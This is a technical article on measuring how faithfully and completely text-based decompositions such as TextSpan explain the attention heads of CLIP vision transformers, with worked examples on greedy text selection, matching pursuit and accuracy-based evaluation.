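# Measuring the faithfulness and completeness of text-based decompositions of CLIP

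## What text-based decompositions of CLIP are, and what it means to test them

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of neural networks that turn images and text into vectors in one shared space. OpenAI released the first of them in 2021. Because the space is shared, a researcher can take a vector from inside the image network and look for sentences whose vectors point the same way. A text-based decomposition does this systematically, by approximating an internal vector, or a collection of them, with a combination of a few directions that come from words or sentences. The result is a short list of texts, such as "An isosceles triangle" and "A sphere". Whether the list can be read as a description of what that part of the network does depends on how good the approximation is, and an approximation can be good in some senses but not others.

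### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear map that takes its output into a shared vector space, usually called the joint space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step takes a batch of pairs (32,768 in their runs), raises the similarity of every image to its own text and lowers its similarity to all the other texts in the batch. Similarity here means cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the vectors' directions, and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

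A model trained this way can sort photographs into classes without further training. We put each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encode the resulting sentences, and assign each image to the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. This is called "zero-shot" classification because it needs no labelled examples from the dataset in question, and zero-shot accuracy is the share of images classified correctly. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million training labels.

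The wording of the texts affects CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet, using the template instead of bare class names added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different templates added another 3.5. Part of the reason is that bare class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" fits both. A text direction is the direction in the joint space given by the embedding of a word or sentence. It is therefore specific to a phrasing, and is at best a proxy for the concept that the phrasing expresses.

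### The image embedding as a sum over heads

Decomposing CLIP part by part is easiest when the image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and adds one extra token, the class token, whose final state becomes the output. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes every token separately. Each block adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream, so the final state of the class token is its initial value plus everything the blocks have added to it.

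An attention block is itself a sum. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head takes a weighted average of the tokens and multiplies it by a fixed matrix of its own. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, combine these facts with the linearity of the final map and write the embedding of an image $I$ as

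$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} c^{l,h}(I) \;+\; u(I).$$

Here $c^{l,h}(I)$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, projected into the joint space, and $u(I)$ is the combined contribution of the MLP blocks and the initial class token. ViT-L-14, the model most of this work studies, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so each image has 384 head contributions, each a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors lie in the same space as the text embeddings, so the inner product of a single head's contribution with the embedding of "An isosceles triangle" is a meaningful number. The score of an image for a class name splits in the same way, into one number per head plus a remainder, before it is divided by the length of the image embedding. That length is the same for every class, so the division does not change which class scores highest.

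The formula leaves out a normalisation step that many versions of CLIP apply just before the final projection. Gandelsman and colleagues record the scale that this step uses for each image, fold it into the projection, and spread the constant part evenly over the terms. The sum stays exact, but the scale depends on all the components, so each head's contribution depends partly on the others.

The usual way to test how much a contribution matters is mean-ablation, which replaces the contribution for every image with its average over a set of images. This removes the variation between images but keeps the constant part. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct contributions of all MLP blocks in ViT-L-14 at once, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Ablating every attention layer except the last four also changed little, but ablating those four as well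 reduced accuracy drastically. For this reason, they and most researchers who followed them study the 64 heads in the last four layers.

These experiments measure direct effects, meaning what a component adds to the output. A component also affects the output indirectly, by changing what later layers receive. This indirect effect can be large, but it does not appear as a separate term in the sum. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced how individual neurons in the MLP blocks, whose direct effects are negligible, affect the output through later attention heads. Mean-ablating these indirect contributions for a single layer of a smaller model, ViT-B-32, reduced accuracy to 29.6%. When they instead ablated the neurons themselves and let the later layers respond to the change, accuracy was 52.3%. They attribute the gap to "self-repair",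 in which later parts of a network compensate for a missing one. The small drop for the MLP blocks in the direct-effect test therefore means that their direct contributions are close to constant, but the network may still depend on their indirect effects.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of language models, repeats three objections to mean-ablation from earlier work: it can put a network into states that don't occur in normal use, its effect on measured performance can be unpredictable, and it removes variation the network may rely on. The first objection matters less for direct effects in CLIP, because no later layer processes the altered vector, which is only compared with the texts. More generally, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that different ways of ablating lead to different conclusions about which parts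 of a network matter, so a result obtained with mean-ablation may not hold under other kinds of ablation.

### Three things to decompose

Once internal vectors lie in the joint space, we can choose what to express in texts. TextSpan, introduced by Gandelsman and colleagues in 2023, takes one head's contributions over many images. It then selects a small set of texts from a fixed list of candidates so that their directions cover as much of the variation in those contributions as possible. The selected texts describe how the head behaves on those images.

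*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that approximates the final embedding of a single image as a sum of a few one- or two-word concepts with non-negative weights. SpLiCE describes the image but does not describe what individual attention heads do.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) presents SITH, a method that needs no images. SITH takes the fixed matrix by which a head multiplies its input, splits it into directions (its singular vectors), and expresses each direction as a weighted mix of concepts. The result describes what the head can add to the embedding for any image.

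### Faithfulness, completeness and plausibility

A list of texts can be convincing even when it is wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reaches its output. Much of the literature had conflated the two. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but has little to do with how the model made the prediction. It also argues that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because a person who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

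In a decomposition of CLIP, a label or a list of texts is plausible if it reads well, for instance because all the texts concern colours. An approximation is faithful to the extent that it reproduces what the model computes. Gentile and colleagues measure fidelity by the cosine similarity between a vector and its reconstruction, and separately measure interpretability by having a language model rate the coherence of the chosen concepts from 1 to 5. This rating measures plausibility, even though no human gives it.

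Faithfulness comes in degrees. Because an interpretation is by definition an approximation that loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find inputs on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs.

Completeness, the third notion, is how much of a head's output, or of the whole embedding, the chosen texts account for. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses the word differently, calling a set of concepts complete if it suffices to recover the model's predictions. To score a set, the paper subtracts chance accuracy from both the best accuracy obtainable from the concepts alone and the model's own accuracy, then divides the first result by the second. A score of 1 means that nothing relevant to the task is missing, and 0 means that the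 concepts do no better than guessing. Completeness in this sense is a property of the set as a whole. In the paper's example, a model computes whether an odd number of its binary inputs are on, and the score drops from 1 to 0 when any one input is left out of the concepts.

Research on circuits, the subsets of a network's parts thought to carry out specific behaviours, defines faithfulness and completeness in yet another way. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a circuit is faithful if it performs nearly as well alone as the full model does, and complete if it includes every component that the model uses for the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) also requires circuits to be minimal, since a circuit can pass both tests and still contain parts that it does not need. The entire network, for example, is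 a perfectly faithful and complete account of itself. Text decompositions have the same trivial solution, because enough independent text directions can reproduce any vector in the joint space exactly, whatever the texts mean. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many texts the decomposition used.

A text label for a head can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the joint space had only two axes, and a head's contributions varied across images with variance 1 along the first axis and variance 4 along the second. The texts "a red photo" and "a blue photo" point in opposite directions along the first axis. The second axis tracks something with no everyday name, such as how blur is distributed towards the corners of the frame. An annotator who sees the two colour texts will call this a colour head, which is plausible and correct about part of what the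 head does. But the label is unfaithful as an account of the whole head, because replacing each contribution with its projection onto the colour texts (the closest vector that multiples of them can make) preserves only a fifth of the variance.

The two texts could instead be "a breeze" and "the letter K", with non-parallel directions that run diagonally across the plane. Every vector in the plane is a combination of those two directions, so projecting onto them leaves each contribution unchanged. The approximation is then perfectly faithful and complete, but nobody could work out from the two texts what the head does.

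### What one can measure

Task accuracy, the test closest to practical use, measures how much zero-shot classification accuracy remains when the approximation replaces the original vectors. An approximation can do well on this test despite losing most of the variance. In the invented example, the colour texts lose four fifths of it but still preserve the ranking of the classes if the class names differ only along the first axis. Accuracy also compares the approximation with human labels, whereas fidelity, as Jacovi and Goldberg describe it, is agreement with the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. An approximation that corrects some of CLIP's errors and introduces as many new ones would show no loss of accuracy, even though its decisions would differ from CLIP's.

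One can instead measure how close the rebuilt vectors are to the originals, by cosine similarity or by explained variance, the share of a head's variation across images that lies within the reach of its texts. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work out how this relates to a model's outputs. They distinguish the reconstruction error RE (the distance between original and rebuilt internal vectors), the fidelity error FE (the distance between the model's outputs with the one and with the other), and the model completeness error MCE (the distance that would remain if one could choose the best possible read-out from the concepts). They prove that

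$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L_g\,\text{RE},$$

where $L_g$ is a limit on how fast the output can change as the internal vector changes. Close vectors thus guarantee close outputs. The reverse does not hold, and Bhalla and colleagues met the gap in practice: their word-based embeddings kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy while often lying no closer to the originals, by cosine similarity, than reconstructions from random vectors. The guarantee also concerns scores and not the winning class, which a tiny change in scores can flip when two classes are nearly tied.

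Projection depends only on the span of the chosen text directions, which is the set of all vectors that can be built from them. Any two texts that span the same plane as "a breeze" and "the letter K" would therefore give the same accuracy and closeness. Testing the texts themselves requires a check of stability, which means running the method again with other candidate texts or on other images and seeing whether it returns the same texts, or at least texts with the same meaning. If a head is labelled a colour head with one list of candidates and a weather head with another, and the reconstructions are equally good, the label depends as much on the list as on the head.

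Interventions are a more demanding test of a label. If a head handles geographic location, removing it should make the model rely less on location and leave its other behaviour largely unchanged. Gandelsman and colleagues tried this with whole heads, and Gentile and colleagues with single directions inside heads. Both compared the results with those of altering randomly chosen components, which is essential because removing almost anything changes a network's behaviour. A successful intervention is evidence that the label helps predict what the component does, but an intervention can succeed even when the label captures only part of the component's role, as "colour" does for the invented head.

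## How TextSpan chooses text directions for an attention head

For each attention head, TextSpan returns an ordered list of $m$ texts from the candidate pool and approximates each of the head's contributions using only those texts. The user sets $m$ in advance. Gandelsman and colleagues used a pool of 3,498 sentences from ChatGPT and values of $m$ between 10 and 60.

### The objective

Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be a head's contributions for $K$ images and $c_{\text{avg}}$ their average. For a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$, let $\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ be the projection onto the span of their text directions. Gandelsman and colleagues define the variance explained by $\mathcal{T}$ as

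$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

Each term takes the difference between one image's contribution and the average, projects it onto the span of the text directions, and squares its length. Dividing the whole expression by the head's total variance (the same expression without the projection) gives a share between 0 and 1. Subtracting the average removes the constant part of a contribution, so a head that added the same vector to every image would have no variance to explain, however long that vector was.

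If the directions could be arbitrary, principal component analysis (PCA) would solve the problem exactly. PCA uses a standard matrix factorisation to find the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. No set of $m$ texts can explain more variance than the first $m$ principal components, so PCA also gives an upper bound. When the directions have to come from a fixed pool, there is no closed-form solution, and trying every set is infeasible because there are about $10^{130}$ ways to choose 60 texts from 3,498. TextSpan therefore searches greedily, adding one text at a time and never revising an earlier pick. As a result, the first ten texts of a run with $m = 60$ are the same texts that a run with $m = 10$ would return.

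A greedy search can miss the best set. Suppose a head's contributions have uncorrelated variances of 3, 1 and 0.2 along three axes, and the pool contains three unit vectors along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5). Individually, they explain variances of 2, 2 and 2.44, so the search starts with (1, 0, 0.5). Adding either of the others brings the total to 3.4. The search never considers the pair (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which explains 4.

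### One round of the search

The algorithm keeps two matrices, $C$ and $R$. Each row of $C$ is the head's contribution for one image. Each row of $R$ is the embedding of one candidate text, projected onto the span of $C$.

TextSpan uses the projection because a head can write into only a small part of the joint space. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) describes how each head first computes a short vector, whose dimension is the network's width divided by the number of heads, and a linear map then carries it into the larger space. In ViT-L-14 the short vector has 64 dimensions, so one head's contributions occupy a subspace of roughly 64 dimensions within the 768-dimensional joint space. The head's output cannot match the part of a text embedding that lies outside that subspace.

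Each round has four steps:

1. Compute $D = RC^{T}$, which holds the inner product of every candidate text with every image's contribution.
2. Find the row of $D$ with the highest variance across images, and add the corresponding text $j^*$ to the list.
3. Subtract from every row of $C$ its projection onto $R[j^*]$, and add that projection to a running approximation $C'$.
4. Subtract from every row of $R$ its projection onto $R[j^*]$.

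A row of $D$ has high variance when the head moves some images much further along the text's direction than others. A text with the same large inner product for every image has zero variance. After step 3, the contributions no longer vary along the chosen direction. Step 4 removes that direction from the remaining candidates, so the vector for a near-synonym of the chosen text shrinks to almost zero. The next round repeats the four steps with the updated contributions and candidates.

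The objective subtracts the average contribution, but the printed algorithm does not subtract it from $C$. This does not affect the variance scores, because subtracting a constant does not change variance. It does affect the approximation, because $C'$ keeps only the part of the average that lies in the span of the chosen texts. The missing part is the same for every image, but it can shift the class scores by different amounts and so change the predicted class.

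### How the length of a candidate affects its score

The score in step 2 mixes two quantities. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the current rows of $C$ along the direction of $R[j]$, then

$$\text{Var}(D[j]) = \lVert R[j] \rVert^2 \, \sigma_j^2 .$$

Choosing text $j$ removes a variance of $\sigma_j^2$ from $C$, regardless of the length of $R[j]$. Steps 3 and 4 divide by the squared length, as a projection requires, but the selection rule does not, so it can choose a long row over a shorter one that would explain more variance.

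Suppose a head's contributions have uncorrelated variances of 4 along $x$ and 1 along $y$, and the candidates are text A with the row (0.5, 0) and text B with the row (0.6, 1). A's score is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ and B's is $4 \times 0.36 + 1 = 2.44$, so the rule picks B. Dividing each score by the row's squared length, 0.25 for A and 1.36 for B, gives the variance each text would explain, 4 for A and about 1.79 for B. The head's total variance is 5, so the rule picks a text that explains 36% of it over one that explains 80%.

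The rule is easier to defend if we take the objective literally. The formula for $V_{\text{explained}}$ projects onto the full text embeddings, including any component outside the head's span. That component adds length but no variance, so a text that lies mostly outside the span explains little by this measure. If the full embeddings of A and B both had length 1.2, A would explain $1/1.44 = 0.69$ and B $2.44/1.44 = 1.69$, so B would be the right first choice. But the algorithm then subtracts the projected row, not the full embedding, so it still removes a variance of 4 if it picks A or 1.79 if it picks B.

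This defence also requires the full embeddings to have equal lengths, and the printed algorithm has no step that makes them equal. Even if the lengths start out equal, the defence applies only to the first pick, because step 4 then works with projected rows and shortens the candidates by different amounts.

In later rounds, leaving out the division has the side effect of avoiding texts whose vectors have mostly been removed. Suppose a candidate nearly duplicates an earlier pick, and step 4 leaves its vector a tenth as long as the original. Without the division, its score is a hundredth of what a full-length vector in the same direction would get. With the division, the two would score the same, and the candidate could be chosen even though its remaining direction has little to do with what the text means. Leaving out the division also means the chosen directions explain somewhat less variance.

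### What the later texts on a list stand for

After TextSpan picks B in the example, step 4 changes A's row from (0.5, 0) to (0.37, −0.22). TextSpan then lists A as its second text, but the corresponding basis vector points 31 degrees away from A's original direction. From the second pick on, each basis vector is the text's projected embedding minus its components along the earlier basis vectors.

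A text's position on the list also does not reliably show how much variance it explains. B came first and explains a variance of 1.79, while what remains of A explains the other 3.21. If the search had begun with A, A would have explained 4 and what remained of B would have explained 1. The total is 5 in either order because the two texts span the plane, but the variance attributed to each depends on which came first.

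This matters when reading TextSpan's labels. For head 8 of layer 22 in ViT-L-14, the first five texts describe photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X. The basis vector for F contains only what the sentence about F adds to the sentence about V, so it has probably lost much of what photos of letters have in common. The fortieth basis vector is what remains of a sentence after TextSpan removes 39 other directions. It may still be informative, but it is not a direction that CLIP's text encoder would produce for that sentence.

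Gandelsman and colleagues checked their labels by taking each of a head's top texts and retrieving the images whose contributions had the largest inner product with the full text embedding. For the first text on a list, this is equivalent to using the basis vector, because the part of the embedding outside the head's span has no effect on the inner product. For later texts, the full embedding and the basis vector can retrieve different images. Images that match a later text are therefore evidence that the head responds to the text, but not that the leftover vector in the basis carries the text's meaning.

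### TextSpan as a form of matching pursuit

Basile and colleagues show that TextSpan is a lightly modified version of Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP), a signal processing algorithm from 2006. SOMP approximates data with a few vectors from a fixed list, called a dictionary.

The oldest method in this family, matching pursuit, approximates a single vector. It finds the dictionary vector whose inner product with the target is largest in absolute value, subtracts the projection onto it, and repeats with the remainder. Dictionary vectors are rarely perpendicular, so each subtraction can put back some of the component that an earlier one removed. Suppose one image's contribution is (2, 1) and the dictionary consists of A = (0.5, 0) and B = (0.6, 1). Matching pursuit picks B with a coefficient of 1.62, which leaves (1.03, −0.62). It then picks A with a coefficient of 2.06, which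 leaves (0, −0.62). The method still has a remainder after two picks, even though a combination of A and B can reproduce the vector exactly.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) corrects this with a least-squares refit. After each pick, it recomputes the coefficients of all the vectors chosen so far to minimize the squared error. In the example, the refit gives B a coefficient of 1 and A a coefficient of 2.8, leaving no error.

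SOMP extends this to many vectors at once, which must all share the same picks. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, set the algorithm out in full and apply it to attention heads in models that generate text. With $C_0$ for the original contributions, $C$ for what currently remains of them and $R$ for the dictionary, each round selects

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| \langle R[j], C[k] \rangle \right|$$

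and then refits by solving

$$W = \arg\min_{W} \lVert C_0 - W R_S \rVert_F ,$$

where $R_S$ contains the rows of all the texts chosen so far, $W$ holds one coefficient per image and chosen text, and the subscript $F$ means that the error is the square root of the sum of squares over all entries. The new remainder is $C_0 - WR_S$. Unlike TextSpan, SOMP never changes the dictionary.

TextSpan reaches the same remainder without a refit because step 4 makes every new basis vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Projecting onto perpendicular vectors one at a time and adding the results gives the least-squares solution, so a refit would change nothing. Both methods also make the same picks. What remains of the contributions is perpendicular to every earlier pick, so its inner product with a full dictionary row equals its inner product with the part of that row that step 4 has left. The 2024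 paper uses this argument in a proof by induction, which holds if both methods start from the same dictionary and score candidates in the same way.

A refit would therefore not make TextSpan's approximation any closer, but it would give coefficients for the texts themselves. For the contribution (2, 1), TextSpan's coefficients are 1.62 for B and 2.8 for the remainder of A, whereas the refit gives 1 for B and 2.8 for A. Both rebuild the same vector, but they give different values for how much of text B is present in an image's contribution.

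### Where the two algorithms differ

One of TextSpan's two modifications is to project the text embeddings before the search begins. Gandelsman and colleagues describe projecting them onto the span of $C$, while Basile and colleagues describe projecting them onto the first principal components of the head's contributions, which could span a smaller space. This difference can affect which texts TextSpan picks. Projecting onto the whole span doesn't change the first round's scores, because the contributions have no component outside it. Keeping only the leading components also discards the parts of each text embedding that lie along the head's low-variance directions, which lowers the scores of texts that depend on them.

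The other modification is to the score. SOMP sums the absolute values of the inner products, while TextSpan uses their variance. Suppose a text has an inner product of 5 with the contribution for every image. SOMP may pick it because the sum is large, but TextSpan gives it a score of zero. SOMP can therefore return texts that describe a head's average output, while TextSpan selects only for texts along which the output varies. The proof of equivalence does not cover this difference, so the original algorithms can produce different lists for the same head.

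### How closely the lists follow the first principal component

TextSpan approximates PCA using texts, so Basile and colleagues tested whether its lists mainly describe a head's first principal component. For each head in the last four layers of the same ViT-L model, they chose five texts with TextSpan and five by applying OMP to the first principal component alone. They scored agreement as the absolute difference, in standard deviations, between the cosine similarity of the two sets and the average similarity between TextSpan's texts and the whole pool. Because the difference is absolute, a high score could in principle mean that the lists are unusually different, so interpreting it also requires reading the texts.

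For the letters head in layer 22, the gap was almost five standard deviations, and the two lists were nearly the same. When Basile and colleagues repeated the test with the second principal component, this head's score was 1.84. OMP then returned two more sentences about letters, but also "A labyrinth" and a description of a photo of Monument Valley. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives head 8 of layer 20 as an example of low agreement on the first component. The two lists for that head shared only some general themes.

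Basile and colleagues conclude that in some heads the first component captures nearly all the essential information about the head's specialised role, while in others the role is spread over several components. But they also found that the first component accounts for an average of only about 10% of a head's variance in the late layers.

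## How much zero-shot accuracy survives the approximation

If a head's first principal component accounts for a tenth of the variance in its output, any five directions account for at most half, so a list of five texts leaves out at least half. The missing variance may not be necessary for classifying images correctly, so Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the heads' full contributions with projections onto text directions and measured how well CLIP classified images.

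### The test on ViT-L-14

They used the ViT-L-14 from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, and ran TextSpan separately on each of the 64 heads in the last four layers. They then rebuilt every image embedding as

$$\hat{M}(I) = \sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,\text{last 4 layers}} \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}(l,h)}\, c^{l,h}(I) \;+\; \bar{u},$$

where $\mathcal{T}(l,h)$ is the text basis of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of everything else, namely the MLP blocks and the 20 earlier attention layers. All 64 replacements happen at once. Because $\bar{u}$ is the same for every image, whatever the rebuilt embedding retains about a particular image comes through the text directions.

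Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the test for $m$ = 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. With 60 texts per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the unmodified model. Some of this 2.48-point loss comes from averaging the other components rather than from the texts. They plotted the results for smaller $m$ but did not give exact numbers.

With no texts, every image would get the same embedding and therefore the same predicted class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, so accuracy would be 0.1%, the lowest possible score in this test. On the completeness scale of Yeh and colleagues, where 0 is chance and 1 is the model's own accuracy, the 60-text bases score at least 0.967. The true score could be higher, because the scale allows the best possible read-out from the concepts, and this test uses only one, comparison with the class names.

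This is a good result, but it takes a lot of texts. Sixty texts for each of 64 heads means 3,840 coefficients per image, five times the 768 numbers in the embedding they approximate. The pool has only 3,498 sentences, so some must appear in the bases of more than one head. The lists that Gandelsman and colleagues print for each head, some labeled "colors" or "shapes", for example, show only the first five texts. We can't infer from the 72.77% how much of the model's accuracy those five would preserve.

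### Why sixty directions recover almost everything

The outputs of a ViT-L-14 head fill only about 64 dimensions because of the fixed matrix by which the head multiplies its weighted average of tokens. Gentile and colleagues write this matrix as $W_{VO} = W_V W_O$. The network's width is 1,024, so $W_V$ is 1,024 × 64 and $W_O$ is 64 × 1,024. Their product is 1,024 × 1,024, but its rank (the number of independent directions it can produce) is at most 64. The output therefore stays in the same 64-dimensional subspace for every image and attention pattern, and the final projection into the joint space cannot add dimensions.

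The normalisation before the final projection rescales the contributions, subtracts a mean and adds a learned constant. Gandelsman and colleagues spread the last two effects over all the terms, so each head's contribution gains a small component along two further directions. Dividing the attention block's output bias among the heads as well can add a third. A head's contributions then span at most 67 of the 768 dimensions, and nearly all of their variance lies in the original 64.

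In a 64-dimensional space, a basis of 60 is only four directions short of reproducing every vector exactly, so it should do well even if its texts have nothing to do with the head. To see how well, suppose we pick an $m$-dimensional subspace at random inside a head's $d$-dimensional output space. Let $P$ be the projection onto it and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the head's contributions, so that the captured variance is the trace of $P\Sigma$. A random choice favours no direction, so $P$ is on average $m/d$ times the identity matrix, and

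$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{tr}(P\Sigma)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}\right] = \frac{m}{d}.$$

No matter how unevenly the variance is spread, with $d = 64$ a random subspace of 60 dimensions captures 93.75% of it on average, and one of 10 dimensions captures 15.6%.

The average does not rule out a large loss, which would occur if the four missing directions were the ones along which the head varies most. TextSpan is unlikely to miss those directions, because it looks for high-variance directions from the first round on.

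The argument also depends on TextSpan first projecting every candidate onto the head's output space, even sentences that have little to do with the head. Without this projection, the 60 directions would be spread over the whole 768-dimensional joint space, where a random 60-dimensional subspace captures only 7.8% of the variance on average. The test would therefore be much harder with the full text embeddings, which the printed objective uses, but it presumably used the approximation that the algorithm returns.

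The same $m$ can be more or less demanding in another model. Heads in the larger ViT-H-14 have 80 dimensions, so a random 60-dimensional subspace would capture 75% of their variance. The ratio of $m$ to the head's dimension is therefore more informative than $m$ alone.

### What small bases can show

The test is most informative when $m$ is small, because a basis of 10 directions cannot succeed just by spanning most of the space. Its accuracy should still be compared with that of random subspaces, which show what the number of directions achieves by itself, and principal components, which give the upper bound.

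Basile and colleagues provide some of what we need to estimate the second. They found that the first component of late heads accounts for about 10%. A random direction in 64 dimensions would account for 1.6%. The last column of this table shows the minimum for larger numbers of components, which assumes that the other 63 share the remaining 90% equally.

| Directions per head ($m$) | Random subspace, average share of variance | Principal components, minimum share |
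|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6% | 22.9% |
| 20 | 31.3% | 37.1% |
| 30 | 46.9% | 51.4% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 65.7% |
| 50 | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| 60 | 93.8% | 94.3% |

Real heads do better than these minimums because their variance is less evenly spread. At $m = 60$, even random directions leave only about 6% of the variance unexplained, so better directions can add little. At $m = 10$, the best directions could in principle explain several times as much as random ones, depending on how quickly the variance falls off after the first component. Basile and colleagues counted how many components are needed to explain 99% of a head's variance on 80,000 ImageNet images, and found that the average number keeps growing from the first layer to the last. The heads that TextSpan describes are therefore among the hardest to summarise with a few directions.

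Gandelsman and colleagues' random baseline differs from the random subspace in the table. They gave TextSpan a pool of 3,498 random vectors and let it search for the best ones, which should explain more variance than directions drawn without a search. At every $m$, ChatGPT's sentences gave higher accuracy than either this pool or a pool of common words. At small $m$, this is evidence that the sentences fit the heads better than arbitrary directions do. At $m = 60$, the choice of pool should hardly matter. A pool of sentences eight times larger gave about the same accuracy there, although it improved accuracy with smaller bases.

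Random vectors are a fairly weak baseline. The random pool was drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which spreads vectors evenly over all directions, while the outputs of CLIP's text encoder favor some directions over others. Sentences may therefore beat random vectors partly because the text encoder was trained to match CLIP's image representations, and not because each sentence describes what a particular head does.

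Gandelsman and colleagues did not compare their bases with principal components. That comparison would split the loss of accuracy into two parts. The gap between all 64 dimensions and the first $m$ principal components is the accuracy lost by using few directions. The gap between those components and the text basis is the accuracy lost by requiring the directions to have names. If ten components kept 70% accuracy and ten texts kept 50%, most of the loss would come from the texts. If both kept 50%, finding better texts might not help much. The text basis could even be more accurate than the components, because principal components maximise variance, not accuracy. Texts that resemble the class names might preserve the ranking of the classes better while explaining less of the variance.

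### Changes that leave accuracy the same

Accuracy depends only on whether the correct class gets the highest probability. For a photo of a husky, suppose CLIP assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "husky", 0.3 to "malamute" and 0.2 to "wolf", and the approximation assigns 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Both classify the photo correctly, but the approximation has lost most of the information that the dog also looks like a malamute. That loss would matter for other uses of the embedding, such as searching for similar images.

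Accuracy also reflects only the net result of corrected and new mistakes, so it can hide many changed predictions. With accuracies of 75.25% and 72.77%, CLIP and the approximation could choose the same class for anywhere from 48.0% to 97.5% of the images. The upper limit applies if the approximation gets 2.48% of the images newly wrong and otherwise copies CLIP's predictions, including its mistakes. The lower limit applies in the unlikely case that the approximation corrects all of CLIP's mistakes (24.75% of the images) and makes new ones on 27.23%.

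Errors can also cancel between heads. Suppose each of the 64 heads adds 1 to the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, and approximating a head changes that number by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each head's error is then typically about half its signal. Summed over all heads, the signal is 64 but the standard deviation of the error is only 4, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The approximation would classify almost perfectly even though it describes every head badly. Replacing one head at a time would not reveal this reliably, since the 63 intact heads could keep the correct class in first place whatever happened to the other one. Measuring how well a basis describes an individual head requires looking at that head's own output.

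Some of what a head does may also be irrelevant to the classes in the test. The difference between two class scores is the inner product of the image embedding with the difference between the two text embeddings, so a test with $K$ classes can depend on at most $K - 1$ directions. With two classes, a single direction decides every prediction. ImageNet's 1,000 classes can involve all 768 dimensions, but some dimensions affect the predictions more than others. For example, head 8 of layer 22, the letters head, may distinguish a photo of a V from a photo of an F, but few ImageNet classes depend on that difference. A basis that lost it might score just as well on ImageNet and do much worse at reading text in images.

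An approximation can even gain accuracy by being less faithful. Basile and colleagues call components "noise" if removing them improves performance on a task, so an approximation that happened to drop one would score higher on that task. Gentile and colleagues produced a similar effect deliberately. Within heads, they strengthened the directions whose concepts resembled a dataset's class names and weakened the others. Accuracy on Flowers 102, a dataset of flower species, rose from 76.5% to 77.5%, although the edits made the model a less faithful reproduction of the original.

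### Stricter measures

The simplest improvement is to report how often the approximation and the original model predict the same class for an image, whether or not that class is correct. This agreement rate would replace the range of 48.0% to 97.5% with a single number, and corrected mistakes would no longer offset new ones. It also directly measures fidelity in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

Agreement still ignores everything below the first place. To include it, one can compare the full class probabilities, which CLIP obtains by multiplying the similarities by a learned constant and applying a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1). If $p_j$ is the original probability of class $j$ and $q_j$ the approximate one, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

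$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For the husky it is 0.52 with natural logarithms, although the predicted class is the same. The value depends heavily on the learned constant, so it is hard to compare between models. It can also be large when the approximation ranks all the classes in the same order as the original but is more confident. Agreement and divergence are therefore more useful together than alone.

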